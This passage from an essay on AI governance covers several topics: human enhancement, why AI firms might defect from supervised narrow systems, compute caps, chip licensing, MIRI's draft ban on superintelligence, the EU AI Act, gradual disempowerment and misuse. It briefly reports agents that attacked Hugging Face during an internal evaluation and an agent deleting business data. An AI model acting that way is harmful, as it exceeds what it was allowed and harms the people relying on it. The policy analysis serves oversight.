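Enhanced people might come to want different things, and the risk depends a good deal on the method. Parents who choose among ten embryos get a child they could have had anyway, so her motives should lie within the normal human range. Hundreds of edits could produce combinations that no human has ever had, and variants that raise intelligence may also affect personality or mental health. An emulation could alter itself directly. MIRI replies that it wants only modest increases, made slowly, in people who are already visibly altruistic. Nobody can observe altruism in an embryo, so with genetic methods society would have to judge character much later, when deciding which adults to trust with the work.

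Enhanced people could also use their abilities to dominate everyone else, as Vinge feared. Benson-Tilsen thinks the answer is wide access. If only a few people had the technology, they could evade the majority's rules, but if most people had it, the majority would also become better at enforcing them. Access would be unequal at first, because IVF and genetic testing are expensive and rich countries would probably offer them earlier. MIRI's authors agree that fear of a seizure of power is reasonable. They think careful institutions could manage this danger, and that it would be far easier to manage than an AI whose motives nobody understands.

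People have long experience of restraining clever and ambitious humans, who need sleep, cannot copy themselves and depend on others for nearly everything. This supports the comparison between genetically enhanced people and AI, but the support is much weaker for emulations, which have none of those limits.

### Compared with the speed of AI

| Method | State in 2026 | Plausible effect on thinking | Delay before it could help |
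|---|---|---|---|
| Brain implants | Trials in paralysed people | Faster output; small studies of memory | Unknown for healthy people |
| Embryo selection | Commercially available | About 3 IQ points | Two decades or more |
| Repeated selection | Works in parts, in animals | Tens of points in theory | Development time, then two decades |
| Editing embryos | Unsafe for many edits | Possibly large | Development time, then two decades |
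| Editing adult brains | Speculative | Unknown | Unknown |
| Emulation | Simplified models of a fly's brain | Very large, through speed and copying | Probably decades |

A child conceived in November 2026 would be about seven months old in March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Implants have improved faster than genetic enhancement. Their speed rose about threefold in nine years, from at most 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to about 10 in Neuralink's trials, and users can now control a computer almost as fast as a healthy person with a mouse. METR's time horizons for AI rose more than 250-fold in about three years. The two measures are not directly comparable, but neither gives any reason to expect implants to catch up.

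A commenter on *Biological superintelligence* made the same objection, saying that emulation and implants good enough to extend the brain would probably come after AGI, and that genetic engineering would probably be too slow as well. AI might shorten the wait by speeding up biology and brain science, for example by finding better genetic scores or decoding neural signals more accurately. *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, in The News International, reports that the company already trains its software on participants' recordings. But AI cannot make a child grow up faster, and regulators need time to see whether an implant or an edited gene causes harm years later.

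Enhancement could matter a great deal if AI progress slowed for several decades or governments stopped it for that long. A ten-year halt would be too short for the genetic methods, because even children selected at its start would still be in primary school when it ended.

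## Whether the arrangement would survive competition

A halt to AI development long enough for genetic enhancement would have to withstand decades of pressure to break it. A milder arrangement, in which companies keep building AI but only as specialised, supervised systems, faces the same pressure. It will last only if those who could break it expect to be worse off if they do.

### Why each side gains by defecting

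Imagine two companies that sell AI. Each can keep to specialised systems under human supervision, or defect by building a general agent that works by itself. The table shows their profits, with the first company's figure first.

| | Second company complies | Second company defects |
|---|---|---|
| First company complies | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| First company defects | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

The first company earns more by defecting whether the second complies (14 rather than 10) or defects (6 rather than 4). The same is true of the second, so both defect and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both complied. Two rival states are in much the same position, except that no court can enforce a promise between them.

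The temptation to defect depends on how much better a general agent is than specialised machines. Gwern Branwen's argument that agents displace advisers suggests a large advantage, but cheap specialists already compete well in routine programming. If the advantage were small enough that a company earned only 9 by defecting against a rival that complied, neither company would want to defect first.

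Companies that compete year after year can also threaten to respond, much as the petrol stations did, though here the public would want the cooperation to succeed. If one defection leads both companies to defect from then on, and δ is again the weight on each year's profit relative to the year before, complying pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which holds if δ is at least 0.5. Each company needs some way to verify what the other is building, because nobody can respond to a secret programme. The threat also fails if the first general agent gives its owner a permanent lead, since the rival may never get a chance to respond.

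Liability directly changes the profit from defecting. Suppose a general agent has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm worth 50. A company that has to pay for the harm loses 5 on average, more than the 4 it gains by defecting. But a company with assets of only 20 can pay no more than that, so its expected loss is 2 and it still defects. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, proposes that the law require financial security for potential harm and impose strict duties of oversight. For now, he opposes making AI systems legal persons, because a manufacturer could then argue that the machine should pay the damages even if it owns nothing. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a special kind of company for AI agents, the A-corp, with its own assets and a human owner. Injured people could then claim against those assets, provided the A-corp held enough.

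Customers can punish a defector too. If hospitals and banks refuse to buy systems they cannot supervise, and their business is worth more than 4, a company no longer gains by defecting. But customers have no such influence over agents that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

### When defecting endangers the defector

A company might also comply because it fears that its own general agent could cause a disaster. Suppose each general agent brings a separate 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost each company 50. A company that defects alone can then expect 14 − 5 = 9, less than the 10 it would earn by complying. If its rival has already defected, it can expect −1 by complying and −3.5 by defecting, so complying is still better.

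The result is less stable if only the first general agent adds to the danger. A company whose rival has already defected then expects a payoff of −1 if it complies and 1 if it defects, so it will defect too. Each company complies only if it trusts the other to comply, and verification helps create that trust.

Aguirre thinks rivals should recognise how dangerous the race to superintelligence is. He argues that it can end in only four ways: somebody stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the rivals destroy each other's capacity to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. A winner would have to disable its rivals' programmes, and nuclear-armed rivals who saw that coming would have a strong reason to attack. He compares the situation to the later Cold War, when American and Soviet leaders realised that a nuclear winter would make even an unanswered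 attack disastrous for the attacker, and significant arms reduction agreements followed.

AI companies are less likely to share such a belief, because their leaders disagree about the danger. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent expects to lose only 0.5 by defecting. If each of ten companies independently has a 10 per cent chance of being that confident, the chance that at least one of them is comes to

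1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent.

### What companies sell and how firms use it

The leading developers mostly sell general systems. In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose flagship, first to selected organisations and then to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI has not removed the underlying skill. Microsoft sells more specialised products, but many are adapted general models.

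Firms that buy such systems do not always get the automation they wanted. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reports that many companies rushed to automate business processes with agents and are now discovering the limits, costs and even legal liabilities, for instance when an agent deletes data the business needs.

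The talk updates *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay in which Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a capability from the products built on it, their early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took them 40 years to rearrange factories around the assembly line, and Narayanan thinks the equivalent change has not really begun for AI.

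One obstacle is reliability. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30 per cent of the time. A firm could safely automate work with the first agent but not with the second, and Narayanan found that ordinary benchmarks give both the same score. Across models released over about two years, his team found that accuracy rose dramatically but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that for now an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high-stakes tasks.

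He also estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If agents make that third ten times as fast, the whole job takes

2/3 + 1/30 = 0.7

of the time it used to, so the engineer is only about 1.4 times as productive.

Narayanan expects skilled workers to become more like crane operators, with the machine doing the heavy lifting and the person in control. His evidence suggests that sudden mass replacement is less likely, but it is weaker evidence that people will stay in control, because a company can keep all its engineers and still have them approve plans they do not understand. AI companies have adopted agents much faster than the rest of the economy, and a dangerous general system would probably appear first in their research. Narayanan says his framework holds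 only until some discontinuity, such as one caused by AI improving itself, makes future effects very different from past ones. He also thinks keeping AI from owning and running companies will take policy and a hard political fight.

Slow adoption can also end abruptly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and machines, finds two patterns. In one, firms gradually reduce the share of people they employ. In the other, firms use only people or only machines, and the human firms suddenly disappear when machine production becomes cheaper. Suppose a human firm makes a product for £100, while a machine firm's cost starts at £160 and falls by £15 a year. For the first three years, there would be no machine firms. By the fifth year, the machine firm's cost is £85 and no human firm can match it. In the model, a gradual rise in unemployment can also come before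 a sudden one, so a few calm years are weak evidence that later change will be slow.

### Limits on computing power, liability and licences

Aguirre's proposals would make defection harder and less profitable. He starts with computing power, measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Governments would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which the model runs at 10²⁰ operations a second. A system running at the speed limit would take 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to perform 10²⁷ operations. Companies would have to report their figures well before reaching either cap.

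These limits are practical to enforce because so few companies make the hardware. ASML alone makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. The chips could carry security features like those that lock a stolen phone. If a chip ran only while it held a short-term licence, a regulator could switch off a model by refusing to renew the licences of the chips it runs on. Timing a chip's reply to a signal could also show roughly where the chip is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within that time must be within 150 kilometres of the station that sent the signal.

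The main weakness of a cap on computation is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable models improved at the same rate, a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 10²⁵ after five years to keep out the same abilities. Cheaper chips would also let smaller groups reach the cap, so Aguirre expects it to delay the problem rather than solve it permanently.

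Under his liability rules, developers of highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence. Victims could sue any company involved, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A developer could avoid the strictest rules by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive, or by guaranteeing that people can control it. A company that can build either a specialist or a general agent would have a financial reason to choose the specialist.

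A regulator would also issue licences in tiers. Developers of the least capable systems would only have to notify the regulator, while developers of the most capable systems would need numerical guarantees of safety before they started building. Aguirre prefers prevention to lawsuits for the largest dangers, since a court can do little after a catastrophe.

### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

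The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Its early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It sets no technical limits and has no means of enforcement. Its value lies in showing possible participants how many others would support a ban, which matters if each would comply only when the others did.

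The following month, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a detailed draft of an international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the agreement would rule out training another model of that size. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running nonstop at full speed would take about two years to reach the training limit.

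The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Such research would be much harder to police than a building full of chips, because a few people can develop a better algorithm with very little equipment. But a ban on large training runs alone would become less effective as methods improved. MIRI (2026) reports widespread calls for an agreement prohibiting superintelligence, though its team acknowledged in the draft that the political will to adopt one did not yet exist.

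Governments have so far done much less. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though an auditor might make defection easier to detect. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The United States and China had also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. None of these steps limits how general or autonomous a system may be.

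### Telling a specialised system from a general one

A rule that favours specialised systems needs a legal test for them. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images from text, or video from text. A model that meets both criteria but can do only a narrow set of tasks does not qualify.

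| System | General-purpose model under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Large model trained only to transcribe speech | No |
| Large model trained only to play chess | No |
| Large language model | Yes |
| Large language model sold only as a tax adviser | Yes, because the way a company sells it makes no difference |
| Network of narrow models that together do many tasks | Probably not, because the definition applies to each model separately |

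The Act's definition depends on what a model can do, so a company cannot reclassify a general model as specialised by changing its instructions or advertising. This is sensible because instructions confine a model poorly. But the Act does not cover a network like the patchwork of agents that Tomašev and colleagues describe. Aguirre's speed limit would handle such a network better because it would apply to connected models as a single system.

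The definition also excludes models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, which suggests that a rule for controlling superintelligence should apply earlier. Aguirre criticises the Act more broadly because it exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American companies, and does not treat superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

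No definition is likely to remove every difficult case. Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe AI services and unsafe general agents. A regulator could use a computation threshold to decide which models to examine, then measure how much retraining each one needs before it can do tasks outside its specialism. That would make it harder to disguise a general model as a narrow one, but it would be expensive, and the regulator would have to decide how many extra skills are too many.

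### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if every company complied, people could gradually lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so businesses need people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

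AI that replaces people in these roles would remove that dependence without seizing power. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that did not. Once a government got most of its revenue from AI companies, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to write laws and explain them. Kulveit and colleagues think that losing human influence in one area would worsen the losses in others. For instance, companies could spend their profits lobbying against laws that protect human jobs.

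People might become richer during much of this process. If an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while human spending rises from 70 to 140, people can buy twice as much as before. But their share of spending falls from 70 per cent to 14 per cent, so producers have much less reason to meet their wants. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

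Gradual disempowerment could happen without a general agent. Thousands of specialised services could replace the same workers, each doing exactly what its owner asked. Keeping machines narrow would therefore not prevent it unless people's work remained valuable or the law gave them power in some other way.

The most direct reply, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that wages could disappear but some people would still own capital and receive a large income from it. Shareholders who want to keep their power will vote to keep it, without having to coordinate with the rest of humanity. But the author expects only a small fraction of people to have such capital. The reply is a good reason to doubt that machines would end up with all the power, but it offers little comfort to people who live on their wages. Ownership also depends on courts and governments continuing to enforce it.

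Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes the feedback that worsens the problem but omits the feedback that could slow it. People notice changes, argue about them and organise against them. Their expectations matter too, as they did for the bank whose depositors might panic. Jedlička thinks the mere approach of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity. He is right that a society is unlikely to drift for decades without serious opposition. But the opposition would have to act in time, because a strike has little effect once an employer can run the business without the strikers.

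*Position* (2026) takes the same view of timing and recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to help citizens. It compares such governments to those that live on oil revenue, as in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Its claim that most people in these countries live in abject poverty is plainly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, though neither is a democracy. Norway has large oil revenues and remains democratic, probably in part because it had strong institutions before it found the oil, which supports acting early. But a tax on AI would also make the state more dependent on AI revenue, so it would need to give citizens a lasting claim on the money.

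*How to Count AIs* considers the objection that its A-corps would speed up disempowerment. It answers that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political. Narayanan says that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be terrible for dignity and democracy, even if those systems were aligned. Legislators can prevent this by requiring companies to have human owners and managers, but it would be harder to ensure that those managers make real decisions.

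### Misuse and concentration of power

People who keep full control of their machines can still use them to harm others. Drexler admits that AI services could help malicious users in ways not yet imagined, though he expects AI to help with detection and defence as well. He also warns of services that harm the people who welcome them, such as games that AI has made more addictive. Services can also cause disruption without any malice, because one person's useful service may threaten another's job or privacy.

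The chapter *Engineering the future* in Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* explains how AI tools remove an existing safeguard. Today, someone who wants a new chemical weapon has to find skilled chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. With a capable and obedient tool, they would not have to persuade anyone. The chapter therefore recommends strict limits on releasing tools that anyone can modify, since users can usually strip out the safety measures.

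The need for many willing helpers also restrains governments. Suppose an illegal order requires 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004 per cent.

If ten operators can do the same work with specialised surveillance systems and drones, that chance rises to about 90 per cent. Each machine could be narrow, supervised and perfectly obedient, and this obedience would be the problem because it would let a few people do what previously required the consent of many.

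Restricting access to dangerous tools makes misuse harder, but it also concentrates power in the companies or governments that hold them. Aguirre suggests spreading the benefits through public and non-profit developers, and through a state fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens. He also wants everyone to have an AI assistant with a legal duty to put its user's interests first. This could help people deal with large companies on more equal terms. The assistant would need limits, since some users want to defraud or attack others. Aguirre would set those limits according to the use and the risk.
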